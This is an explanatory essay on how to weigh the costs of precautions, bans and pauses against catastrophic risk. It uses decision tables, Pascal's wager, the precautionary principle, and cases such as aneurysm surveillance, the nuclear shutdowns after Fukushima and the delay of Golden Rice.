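# The cost of delay: weighing precautions and pauses against catastrophic risk

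## What a precaution can cost

A precaution is a measure taken against a possible harm before anyone has established that the harm is real. Some precautions are bans with no end date. Others are pauses, which halt the development or use of a technology but are meant to end on a set date or once some condition is met. Delaying a technology also delays its benefits, and the cost of delay is whatever people lose in the meantime, including the lives that the technology would have saved. Weighing that cost against the chance of a catastrophe is a problem for decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and for the economics of risk.

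Surgeons often face a small version of this problem. An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's main artery, in the belly. If it bursts, the patient usually dies. A surgeon can repair it beforehand, but some patients die of the repair. England's health service therefore scans most smaller aneurysms regularly instead of repairing them, and refers men for treatment once the bulge is 5.5 cm wide. In *Safety of Men With Small and Medium Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms Under Surveillance*, Oliver-Williams, Sweeting and colleagues (2019) followed 18,652 of these men. Over about 50,000 person-years, 31 aneurysms ruptured and 29 of those men died. Among men just below the threshold, at 5.0 to 5.4 cm, the rupture rate was 0.40 percent a year. Planned repair in British hospitals killed about 1.4 percent of patients.

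Suppose 10,000 men have aneurysms just below the threshold. If surgeons operate on all of them now, about 140 die in hospital at that rate. If they all wait a year, about 40 aneurysms rupture and about 37 men die. Waiting leads to far fewer deaths in that year, but the comparison understates its risk because the men who waited still have an aneurysm, which has probably grown, while those who had surgery no longer do.

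*A primer on infrarenal abdominal aortic aneurysms* (Hertzer, 2017) reviews four randomised trials that compared the long-term results of early repair and of waiting with scans. Between 31 and 76 percent of the patients assigned to wait eventually had a repair, depending on the trial and the length of follow-up. Survival was about the same in both groups, apart from a marginal advantage for early surgery after eight years in one trial. All four teams concluded that waiting with scans was as safe as early repair below 5.5 cm (5.0 cm in one trial). The case for repair is stronger for larger aneurysms. Hertzer cites pooled rupture rates of 3.5 percent a year at 5.5 to 6.0 cm and 6.3 percent above 7 cm, though these come from patients too ill for surgery and may not apply to fitter ones. Both repair and waiting carry some risk at any size, so doctors aim to operate when the risk of rupture exceeds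 the risk of repair.

### Decision tables and expected value

Decision theorists set out a choice of this kind in a table. Each row is an act, something the chooser can do. Each column is a state, something outside the chooser's control that affects the result. Each cell holds the outcome of that act in that state. The standard illustration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella, with a number in each cell for how good the outcome is:

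| | It rains (probability 0.6) | It stays dry (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, unencumbered: 10 |

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely something is. Many theorists read it as a degree of confidence, others as an objective chance. The expected value of an act is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that act:

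EV(A) = Σ P_A(o) × V(o)

Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So the walker should take it. (Philosophers usually write "expected utility", because the numbers stand for the strength of the chooser's preferences.)

Suppose the values were slightly different: 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet, and 8 for a dry walk with free hands. The chance of rain and the ranking of the outcomes are the same, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4. The walker therefore has to know how much worse getting wet is than carrying the umbrella, not just that it is worse.

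The umbrella is a precaution, and the right-hand column of the table shows its cost. On a dry day, the walker who brought it has 5 instead of 10. Because of that cost, her decision depends on the probability of rain. With the original values, taking the umbrella is better only if the chance of rain is above one half.

The estimated probability that an aneurysm will rupture, 0.40 percent, comes from counting ruptures, and even so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.73 percent. Decision theorists say a choice is made "under risk" when the chooser knows the probabilities and "under uncertainty" when she lacks some or all of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), only idealised cases such as fair dice clearly count, strictly speaking, as choices under risk. Treating a real probability as known is therefore a simplification, and it is much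 safer for a machine part with a long service record than for a new type of part whose failure rate experts have to guess.

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty, a more severe condition, as one in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are or how to value the outcomes. In *Is There a Precautionary Principle?*, the legal scholar Stone (2001) contrasts someone building a house on a fire-prone hillside, who can consult tables of past losses, with a regulator of genetically modified organisms, who had almost no comparable history when Stone wrote and had to allow for harms that nobody had yet imagined. The regulator could still compute an expected value from guesses, but the guesses would determine the answer. Some theorists prefer to drop the probabilities and use a rule such as maximin,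 which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

### Five kinds of cost

The most obvious costs of a precaution are money and effort. In Stone's example, a builder has a house worth $200,000 and an expected fire loss of $200 a year. She may dislike the risk enough to pay $250 a year to be rid of it. Paying more than the expected loss isn't irrational, and most people do it when they buy insurance. But $250 is the most she should spend. She can divide it among smoke detectors, fire-retardant materials and an insurance premium in whatever mix is cheapest, but a precaution that costs $2,000 a year isn't worth buying, even though the fire risk is real.

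Other precautions cost little money but take a great deal of time. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals postponed many planned operations, partly because recently infected patients had more complications and partly to keep beds free. For cancer patients, the delay was itself a risk. *Global elective breast- and colorectal cancer surgery performance backlogs* includes the results of a meta-analysis by Whittaker and colleagues (2021) on surgery for colorectal cancer. A four-week delay was associated with a 13 percent higher death rate, and a twelve-week delay with a 57 percent higher one. This amounts to one additional patient harmed for every 35 who waited four weeks and for every 10 who waited twelve. These are associations, and patients who waited longer may have differed in other ways. If the delays did cause the harm, most of those patients still benefited from surgery, but later than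 they could have, and some never benefited.

A precaution can also bring a substitute risk, a danger that it creates or prolongs while reducing another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* retells a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it but will harm land animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, a treatment that works is worthwhile because it replaces −12 with −5. If the lake would have recovered by itself, the treatment harms the animals needlessly. If the lake dies despite the treatment, the total is −17, which is worse than any possible outcome of leaving it alone. Prolonged dangers are harder to notice because they already existed. For example, a country that refuses nuclear plants may keep the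 hazards of burning fossil fuels.

A precaution can also keep people from learning what they can only learn by using a thing. Before airbags went into cars in large numbers around 1990, engineers tested them in simulated crashes with dummies of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women, and adjusted the design. Airbags on the road still caused a considerable number of injuries, mostly minor, and engineers made them much safer by studying real accidents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk. A rule that kept airbags out of cars until tests had revealed every fault would have held back the evidence needed to find those faults. But people were injured while engineers learned, and nobody can rely on learning from accidents when the first one could be catastrophic.

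Finally, a temporary measure may become permanent, depending largely on the condition for lifting it. The World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1982, would halt activities whose possible adverse effects "are not fully understood". Stone objects that nobody ever fully understands the effects of anything, so a halt on those terms would never end. By contrast, the advice to postpone surgery after a COVID-19 infection rested on something doctors could measure, deaths after surgery at different intervals, and *Preoperative COVID-19 and Postoperative Mortality in Cancer Surgery* cites studies in favour of cutting the wait from seven weeks to two. A pause with a testable condition can be shortened as evidence comes in. Without such a condition, the delayed benefits may never come, and the other costs keep accumulating.

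### The precautionary principle in two wordings

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn "better safe than sorry" into a rule for governments. Its supporters had good reason to want one, because regulators had often waited for scientific proof of harm until it was too late to prevent severe damage, as with asbestos and lung disease. The principle has no single agreed text, but writers on the subject usually cite two, which treat cost very differently.

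Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" are not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. They are to apply this precautionary approach "according to their capabilities". The declaration also warns, in Principle 11, that environmental standards suited to some countries may impose unwarranted economic and social costs on others.

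Six years later, 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists met at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters in the United States. In a statement included in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they declared that when an activity threatens to harm health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that the activity's proponent should bear the burden of proof. The statement does not mention the cost of those measures. The omission was probably deliberate, because the participants thought that existing methods, including cost-benefit analysis, gave new products and technologies the benefit of the doubt.

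Under the Rio Declaration, a government may not refuse a measure merely because the science is unsettled, but it may still refuse because the measure costs too much for what it would achieve, or because the country can't afford it. The declaration does not define "cost-effective", so it is unclear how much room this leaves. Economists often use the term for the cheapest way to reach a given goal, which leaves open whether the goal is worth reaching. Stone is puzzled that supporters of the principle accepted the qualification at all. He also complains that the declaration addresses a question few people were asking, when the usual dispute is over how much to do, given what is known about both the science and the costs.

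Under the Wingspread wording, an advocate can call for a measure as soon as there is a threat, without saying what the measure costs. Stone tests a similar formula from the movement's literature with a hypothetical activity that has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of environmental damage and an expected net benefit of $10 million with all risks included. The expected damage is only $10,000, and most people would let the activity go ahead, but nothing in the Wingspread text supports that decision. The text comes closest when it requires decision-makers to examine "the full range of alternatives, including no action". This could let them consider costs if "no action" includes taking no precaution, but the phrase may well mean giving up the activity, which would leave costs out.

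### Free, cheap, or worth the price

Defenders of a precaution may claim that it has no drawbacks, that its drawbacks are small, or that its benefits outweigh them. People often treat these claims as the same, although each needs different evidence.

A precaution with no downside leaves nobody worse off in any column of the table. If the umbrella weighed nothing, its row would read 10 and 10. Leaving it at home could never turn out better, so any chance of rain would be reason enough to take it. Nobody would have to estimate the probability, which makes it attractive to claim that a precaution has no downside when nobody can estimate the probability. Few precautions meet this standard. Even the careful scanning of small aneurysms, which the trials support, does not meet it, because 29 men died of ruptures while they waited.

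Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on how bad and how likely the harm is, as well as on what the precaution costs. Hardly anyone doubts that an airline should hold a flight when an engine may be defective. The delay is justified because a crash would be so much worse than the loss of a few hours. Stone remarks that it is worth $1 to prevent a loss of $10, and that few people would pay $100. This assumes that the loss would otherwise happen. If the chance of it is one in a hundred, the expected loss is ten cents, and even $1 is too much to pay for anyone without a strong dislike of risk.

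Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on its drawbacks, on how likely and how bad the harm is, and on how much the precaution reduces the probability of that harm. A precaution with serious drawbacks can still be worth taking. Repairing a large aneurysm carries a roughly one in seventy chance of death in hospital, and surgeons still recommend it to patients fit enough to have it.

Someone defending a precaution may show that it costs little and then mistakenly reason as if it cost nothing. If the cost is ignored, any chance of the harm, however remote, is enough to justify the precaution. Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that a person should believe in God because belief risks so little and may gain so much, is the most famous argument of this kind.

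## The one-sided bet: arguments that give precaution no cost

Pascal's wager is an example of a one-sided bet, a choice presented as if we could only gain or break even by taking one option. People often defend bans and pauses this way, arguing that the precaution saves us if the danger is real and that we lose nothing if it isn't.

### How a zero settles the choice

Take a danger that would do 100 units of harm and a precaution that would prevent all of it at no cost.

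| | The danger is real | The danger is unreal |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | 0 | 0 |
| Go ahead without it | −100 | 0 |

Taking the precaution is better than not taking it by 100 if the danger is real, and equally good if it isn't. Decision theorists would say that taking it dominates, meaning that it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the precaution's advantage in expected value is 100 × p, which is positive for any p above zero. Someone who puts p at one in two and someone who puts it at one in a billion should therefore both take the precaution.

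The reasoning also works for people who have no idea what p is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* illustrates this with a magician's coin, which might be fair, two-headed or biased to any degree. You can bet on either side for free and win $1 if you are right, and you get an extra $1 for choosing heads, whatever the result. If the coin lands heads, a bet on heads pays $2 and a bet on tails pays nothing. If it lands tails, both bets pay $1. You should therefore bet on heads, even though you know nothing about the coin. Such an argument fails only for people who give the favourable state a probability of exactly zero.

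Now suppose taking the precaution loses 1 unit when the danger is unreal, so that the top right cell holds −1. Going ahead is then better in that column, so the precaution no longer dominates. Its advantage is 100p − (1 − p), which is above zero only if p is greater than 1 in 101. Counting the same loss when the danger is real raises the threshold to 1 in 100. Someone who puts the danger at 1 in 50 should take the precaution, but someone who puts it at 1 in 1,000 should not. They now have to argue about the probability, which they could ignore when the cell held zero.

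### From Arnobius to Pascal

According to Franklin's *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, the Christian writer Arnobius was probably the first to argue this way about a decision made in doubt. In about 300 CE, Arnobius wrote that nobody can prove anything about the future, and that it is more rational to hold whichever of two uncertain beliefs offers some hope. If the promise of salvation is empty, "there is no danger" in having believed it. If it is true, the unbeliever suffers "the greatest loss". The claim of no danger was doubtful even at the time, because the emperor Diocletian began persecuting Christians in 303.

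Franklin rewrites the passage as an argument for cutting carbon emissions. If the warnings about the climate prove groundless, there is "no danger" in having made the cuts, "even if some inconvenience". But an inconvenience is a cost, so making the cuts is no longer the best choice in every case. Franklin thinks the parallel suggests that people commonly accept such reasoning when a risk is genuine. They may be right to, but only because they already think the risk is large compared with the inconvenience.

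Two writers of the 1630s admitted that faith required a sacrifice but argued that it was small. The French Jesuit Antoine Sirmond wrote that any sensible person would endure a pinprick for a quarter of an hour rather than risk endless torment. The English theologian William Chillingworth asked who would not spend a penny on "any little hope" of gaining a hundred thousand pounds. A pound was 240 pence, so in expected value the penny is worth spending if the chance is better than one in 24 million. Almost any real hope is better than that, but there is still a threshold, and it rises with the stake. Someone staking ten pounds needs a chance better than one in 10,000.

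The French mathematician Blaise Pascal left his version in unfinished notes, which according to the encyclopedia contain four arguments. He first claims that reason cannot decide whether God exists, but that everyone must bet one way or the other. He writes of betting that God exists, "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." This is a dominance argument, and as before, it assumes that the bettor has nothing to lose. Pascal then imagines an opponent who replies that he "may perhaps wager too much". A believer gives up some worldly pleasures, and if there is no God, he gives them up for nothing. Pascal does not insist that the loss is zero, and moves to an argument that compares expected values.

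Suppose that God's existence is as likely as not and that betting on God costs the one life you have. A prize of two lives would make the bet even, since ½ × 2 = 1, and a prize of three would make it favourable. Many sceptics would reject the figure of one half, but Pascal's next argument does not depend on it. This is the argument that philosophers usually call Pascal's wager. The prize is now an eternity of happiness, which he treats as infinitely valuable:

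EV(bet on God) = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f = ∞

Here p is any positive probability that God exists, and f is the value of a believer's life if there is no God. Betting against God has only a finite expected value, so betting on God has the higher expected value however small p is.

The table now includes the believer's sacrifice as part of f, but the answer is the same whether he gives up an hour a week or every earthly pleasure. A precaution that requires no sacrifice has a positive advantage for every p because there is nothing to subtract. An infinite prize has the same effect, since infinity minus any finite sacrifice is still infinity. An advocate who calls human extinction an infinite loss may admit that a ban requires large sacrifices, but their size no longer affects her conclusion.

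The infinite prize also fails to single out one act. Suppose you toss a coin and bet on God only if it lands heads. The expected value is still infinite, because half of infinity is infinity. Going out for a hamburger also has infinite expected value if there is some chance that you will end up a believer. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson discuss a repair that replaces infinity with a very large finite number. Pascal's possible readers are finite in number, so one of them has the lowest positive probability that God exists, and a prize large enough to persuade that reader will persuade all the others. But the size of that prize depends on the reader's probability and on what the believer gives up. If the most sceptical reader puts the chance at one in a million, the prize must be worth more than a million times the sacrifice. Somebody therefore has to estimate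 both, and philosophers still disagree about how much weight tiny probabilities of vast losses deserve.

Pascal ends with another dominance argument. He claims that the believer will become honest, humble and a true friend, and will gain even in this life. If that is correct, the believer is better off whether or not God exists, and even a convinced atheist should agree to the bet. But the atheist's reason would then be the benefits in this life. Similarly, a factory owner who saves money by installing a filter has a reason to install it even if the smoke is harmless.

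### When the precaution might cause the catastrophe

In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson took an old objection to Pascal's wager and applied it to precautions. Turner and Hartzell explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004) that Manson thinks every version of the precautionary principle specifies a kind of damage, a level of knowledge about whether an activity causes it, and a remedy. In the version he calls the catastrophe principle, if an activity might, for all anyone knows, cause a catastrophe, that is reason enough to impose the remedy.

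Critics object that Pascal considers only one god. The eighteenth-century philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way. There could also be a god who rewards people for following the evidence and severely punishes those who believe out of prudence. Manson argues that, likewise, a precaution could always lead to a catastrophe of its own. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, repeats Manson's example, in which cuts to greenhouse gas emissions cause a worldwide depression, militarist regimes come to power, and nuclear war follows.

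The table then needs another column. Let C be the size of either catastrophe, p the probability that the activity causes one, and q the probability that the precaution does:

| | The activity leads to catastrophe (p) | Neither does (1 − p − q) | The precaution leads to catastrophe (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | 0 | 0 | −C |
| Go ahead without it | −C | 0 | 0 |

Neither act dominates. If we know only that p and q are both above zero, we have no reason to prefer either act. If we can compare p and q, the precaution's advantage is (p − q) × C, minus any other losses it causes. Anyone defending the precaution therefore has to show that the feared catastrophe is more likely than the one the precaution might cause.

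Turner and Hartzell point out that Manson's objection applies to a principle with the weakest possible knowledge condition. A stricter principle could require some preliminary evidence that the activity does harm and some reason to think the harm would be serious. Manson's scenario, in which emissions cuts lead to nuclear war, might well fail that test. But Turner and Hartzell don't think this solves the problem, because someone then has to decide how much evidence is enough. A high standard would exclude the uncertain cases the principle was meant for, while a low one may leave regulators knowing too little about the causes to tell which remedy would work.

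Franklin gives the "many catastrophes objection" less weight. He observes that the committees responsible for risks at nuclear power plants do not abandon precautions because of it. They deal with the risks that, to their knowledge, have a real chance of happening, and he thinks they can assign a merely imagined danger a probability of zero until someone offers a halfway reasonable argument for it. This rule is sensible for a familiar machine but riskier for a new technology, where the lack of an argument may only mean that nobody has looked for one. The rule also counts against some precautions, because a catastrophe that their advocates have merely imagined must get a probability of zero too.

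In *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, the philosopher Stephen Haller considers models of global systems that predict catastrophe if certain human activities continue. Using arguments parallel to those of Pascal and the American philosopher William James, he contends that prudence gives us a reason for precaution even if the models do not convince us. According to the publisher's summary of Haller's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2002), such models can reveal only possible futures, not probable ones. If so, Manson can reply that a nuclear war brought on by emissions cuts is also a possible future. Haller can answer him only if the models provide at least some evidence that one future is more likely than the other, which means comparing probabilities.

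Rendall's answer is the most convincing of these. He concedes that if a catastrophe were infinitely bad, both cutting emissions and refusing to cut them would have infinite expected losses, with no way to choose between them. The devastation of the planet, however, would be an enormous but finite loss, so the probabilities still matter. Scientists have a well-developed account of how greenhouse gases do harm, and good evidence that higher concentrations are more dangerous. Manson's story about nuclear war has no comparable support. So for climate change, p is well above q.

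Rendall also considers a harder case, adapted from the political theorist Jon Elster. Television signals might attract visitors from space, who might destroy the earth or save it from some other threat. The two chances are unlikely to be exactly equal. If we have a vague hunch that destruction is slightly more likely, should we stop broadcasting? Rendall does not dismiss the question. He notes that it was reasonable for the physicist Arthur Compton to consider the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, even if it was only about three in a million. But physicists could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn, whereas we have only a hunch about whether the visitors are more likely to destroy the earth or save it, and a different hunch would reverse the advice. Rendall's answer to Manson therefore works where there is evidence about which option is more dangerous. Even then,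 precaution has its ordinary costs, so evidence that emissions are more dangerous than emissions cuts does not settle how deep the cuts should be.

### The same bet in reverse

People who want to go ahead can make the same mistake. A patient with a fatal disease may say she has nothing to lose by trying an untested drug, because she will die anyway. She counts the loss as zero if the drug kills her, but she would lose the time she has left. Suppose the drug will either kill her at once or give her 80 more years, and she values every year equally. If she has a week to live without the drug, it is worth taking when the chance of success is better than about 1 in 4,200. If she has 40 years, the chance has to be better than one half. She will die eventually in both cases, but that is close to a good reason for taking the drug only when she has very little time left.

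The phrase is even less helpful when the gamble involves a whole population. A technology that might save the dying but might also kill everyone puts healthy people at risk too, along with any generations that would have followed them. People can also usually delay using the technology instead of giving it up. Those who would benefit may still be alive in five years, when it may be safer, so the table should include a row for waiting.

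Another version of the mistake concerns the people who die because of a delay. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes such deaths in his London Review of Books review (2008) of *Worst-Case Scenarios*, a book by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. While regulators test a new drug, people continue to die of the disease. Many people believe that bans on genetically modified crops "might well result in many deaths", presumably from hunger. Sunstein does not vouch for such claims, but he wants governments to take responsibility for the dangers they create as well as those they prevent.

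That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes testing does no harm, but counting only the deaths from delay leaves out the harm that testing might prevent and how likely that harm is. Suppose a drug will save ten lives a day if it is safe. Delaying a safe drug for a 100-day trial would then lead to 1,000 deaths. Suppose also that the drug may have a hidden fault that would kill 30,000 people before doctors noticed, and that the trial would find it. The trial saves lives on average if the chance of such a fault is greater than 1 in 31, so it is worth running at 5 percent but not at 2 percent.

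### The one percent doctrine

The precaution with a new drug is to wait, but in security policy it may be to attack. In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, US Vice President Dick Cheney learned that a former chairman of Pakistan's atomic energy commission had met Osama bin Laden that summer. His advisers began to discuss how likely it was that the man had offered to help al-Qaeda obtain a nuclear weapon. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reports that Cheney answered that if there was a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". According to *Doctrinal Errors* in The American Prospect, this rule guided US policy for years and made mere suspicion the threshold for action.

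If a threat has a one percent chance of being real, a response that would remove it entirely is worthwhile only when the response costs less than one hundredth of the harm. Officials who treat the threat as certain will act whenever the response costs less than the harm itself, so they may accept costs up to a hundred times too high. That limit holds only if they compare the cost with the harm. According to Waldron's review, Sunstein objects that the doctrine does not adequately address the costs of responding.

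Precautions can do moral harm as well as cost money. Waldron points out that if torture is justified when a prisoner certainly knows where a nuclear bomb is, the doctrine would justify it when there is a one percent chance that he knows. The invasion of Iraq shows how large the other harms can be. Waldron suggests that officials who sincerely suspected Saddam Hussein of having weapons of mass destruction might have put the chance at one in five or one in three. He had none, and the invasion led to tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqi deaths, sectarian violence and a long occupation that left the United States unable to use force against other threats. Waldron believes that the war's real purpose was to make an example of a defiant regime, so the doctrine may not explain the decision. But even a one in three chance that the weapons existed would not have justified the war without an estimate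 of its harm and expense.

In *Precaution against Terrorism*, Stern (2006) treats the US security strategy of September 2002 as an application of the precautionary principle. Like the Wingspread statement, the strategy shifted the burden of proof, requiring "rogue" states to show that they harboured no terrorists or weapons of mass destruction. Stern argues that any action against one risk may introduce others, and that precautions against terrorism are likely to be large and expensive, leaving less for everything else. She wanted proposed national security precautions to go through a review process, as already happened in health and environmental policy.

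The doctrine also had no rule for deciding which catastrophes it covered. Bertram (2008) notes in *The one per cent doctrine* that the US government did not respond to climate change as if disaster were certain. If a one percent chance were enough, officials would have had to act against climate change too, and against any catastrophe that their own actions had a one percent chance of causing. They avoided this by applying the doctrine only to some threats, without comparing the probabilities and costs of the rest.

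### When the reasoning is nearly sound

Some precautions are so cheap that people can agree to them while disagreeing about the danger. Rendall adapts a fire insurance example from the economist Martin Weitzman. One adviser puts the chance that a house will burn down this year at 1 in 10,000, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. The owner thinks the first adviser has a 60 percent chance of being right and the second has a 40 percent chance. Her overall probability of a fire is therefore 0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.00046. The insurance would be worth $500,000 to her after a fire, so its expected benefit is $230 a year. The premium is $200, so she should buy the insurance.

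Whether a $200 premium is worth paying depends on the probability of a fire, even though the premium is tiny compared with the value of the house. If the owner trusted the first adviser a little more, at 70 percent, the expected benefit would be $185 and she should not buy the insurance, unless she dislikes risk enough to pay extra. If the premium were only $20, it would not matter which adviser was right, because the insurance would be worth $50 a year even on the lower estimate. Someone who thought the chance of a fire was one in a million should still refuse the $20 policy, since the expected benefit would be 50 cents.

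The reasoning is nearly sound when a precaution works as its advocates claim, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks even on the lowest seriously defensible estimate of the danger, and there is no comparable evidence that it could cause a catastrophe itself.

Searching for asteroids that might hit the earth probably meets these conditions. The telescopes cost money, but nobody has to give up a useful technology while astronomers search. Asteroids have struck the earth before, and looking for them does not make an impact more likely. A spacecraft that can deflect asteroids is a less clear case, because a government that can push one away from the earth might also be able to push one towards it.

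A good case for one asteroid survey does not justify every larger one. Turner and Hartzell observe that we can nearly always imagine a further measure that would reduce a risk a little more. Each new telescope will tend to find asteroids that are smaller or harder to see than those already listed, and eventually another telescope will not be worth buying. Astronomers can only tell when they have reached that point by counting what the telescopes cost.

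## What past precautions cost, and why the cost is overlooked

Some precautions have lasted long enough for researchers to estimate what people lost because of them. To do that, researchers have to work out what would have happened without the precaution, which nobody observed. They usually compare places that took the precaution to different degrees or model the world without it, and the estimate is unreliable if the comparison is poor.

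### Reactors closed after Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Utilities shut down the country's other reactors over the following months, and by May 2012 none was running. The utilities replaced the lost power with fossil fuels and raised electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi argue in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that the higher prices led people to use less energy, which increased deaths in very cold weather. Prices rose by different amounts across regions because some had relied more on nuclear power than others, and the economists used those differences to estimate the number of deaths. They estimate at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold a little over a quarter of Japan's population.

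They compared this with about 1,232 deaths from the accident, almost all caused by the evacuation rather than radiation. They concluded that the decision to stop nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. But closing reactors after an accident can only prevent future ones, so the shutdown would have had to prevent at least one accident as deadly as Fukushima in four years to make up for the deaths from cold. This counts strongly against the shutdown, though it leaves out the chance of a much worse accident and the losses of the many people who had to leave their homes. Neidell and colleagues published the work in a journal two years later under a more modest title, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021).

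Germany also reacted to Fukushima, closing about half of its nuclear capacity in 2011 and its last three reactors in 2023. In *Out of phase*, Deschenes (2022) explains how he and fellow economists Stephen Jarvis and Akshaya Jha estimated the effect of the 2011 closures. They trained a machine-learning algorithm on data from German power plants for 2010 to 2019 to predict each plant's hourly output from electricity demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits. They then compared a scenario with the closures to one in which the reactors kept running. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output, even after the economists allowed for faster investment in renewables.

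*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022) estimates that the closures cost between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from the higher risk of death from breathing polluted air. A 2019 draft put the toll at 1,100 deaths a year and attributed $8.7 billion of the $12.2 billion total cost to pollution, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The pollution cost works out to nearly $8 million per death, so the total depends heavily on the value economists place on avoiding a death. *Nuclear phase-out* cites a simulation by Knopf and colleagues in which keeping the plants open until 2038 would also have avoided 45 to 70 million tons of carbon dioxide.

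In return, Germany had less nuclear waste to store and a lower risk of a nuclear accident. Jarvis concludes that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the probability or the cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a major accident would do €500 billion of damage. Even at the lowest estimate of their cost, €3 billion a year, the closures would be worthwhile only if they removed a yearly accident risk of at least 0.6 percent. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years, with two accidents that released large amounts of radiation. At that rate, the eight reactors that Germany closed in 2011 had a combined accident risk of about 0.1 percent a year. German reactors may have been safer than average or, as they aged, less safe, but they would have needed to be about six times as dangerous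 as average to justify closing them.

### Golden Rice

Vitamin A deficiency blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Golden Rice is genetically modified so that its grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Scientists had a prototype in 1999, and breeders expected the first commercial varieties by 2002.

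*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates what India lost through a ten-year delay in introducing Golden Rice, using the pessimistic scenario of an earlier study. In that scenario, the rice would have saved about 204,000 life years annually, or roughly 9 percent of the 2.3 million India loses each year to vitamin A deficiency. (These are disability-adjusted life years, which count years of illness as well as years lost to early death.) Over ten years, the loss comes to about 2 million life years. Discounting later years by 3 percent a year gives the paper's headline figure of 1.4 million.

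They also asked how large a hidden cost the Indian government must have feared for the delay to make sense. In their model, the government can approve the rice now or wait for information that will show whether its fears are justified. Waiting makes sense only if the feared cost is larger than

G* = N × (μ + (1 − q)h) / (μ + h)

Here N is the net benefit of approving the rice at once if the fears are groundless, estimated at $2.76 billion. The discount rate μ is about 0.03, q is the probability that the fears will prove groundless, and h is the rate at which decisive information arrives. With q at one half and h at 0.1, which means an average wait of ten years, the threshold is about $1.7 billion, or 85 times the cost of introducing the rice. This calculation values a life year at only $500, and a higher value would raise the threshold further. Anyone who defends the delay on these assumptions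 has to believe in a danger of at least $1.7 billion, though the result does not show that the fears were wrong.

Critics mostly dispute the date from which the delay is counted. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover studied Golden Rice in the Philippines and found little evidence that activists had held it up, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* (2016). The rice had done badly in test plots, breeders were still struggling to match the yields of ordinary varieties, and nobody had yet applied for approval. Activists destroyed one plot in 2013, but there were many others over many years. It was also unclear whether severely undernourished children could convert the beta-carotene into vitamin A, or how much of it would survive storage and traditional cooking. Meanwhile, the Philippines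 had greatly reduced vitamin A deficiency by other means.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) say in their reply, *Golden Rice*, that regulation slowed the breeding as well as the approval. Because regulators approve each genetic insertion separately, breeders had to cross a single insertion into local varieties instead of modifying many varieties at once. That would have been faster, but the approvals would have been very expensive. Vitamin A deficiency was still common in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa despite the alternatives to golden rice.

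Both sides may be partly right, because a crop can have poor yields and still reach farmers later than it would have under lighter rules. But the estimate depends heavily on when a usable rice would have been ready. By Wesseler and Zilberman's figures, the loss by 2012 falls from 1.4 million life years to about 660,000 if that date was 2007. If the rice would not have been ready by 2012 under any rules, the loss is zero. The 1.4 million is best read as the loss from the delay if the breeders' early hopes were realistic.

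Philippine regulators approved commercial growing of the genetically modified rice in 2021. In April 2024, the Court of Appeals in Manila revoked the permit, according to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. The judges reasoned that conflicting scientific views created "potentially severe and grave threats", and banned commercial growing until government agencies submitted "proof of safety". Regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already assessed the rice as safe to eat. Even so, the ruling may not have delayed much. GMWatch, a website that campaigns against genetically modified crops, quotes Glenn Stone as saying after the ruling that the rice was still not ready for release.

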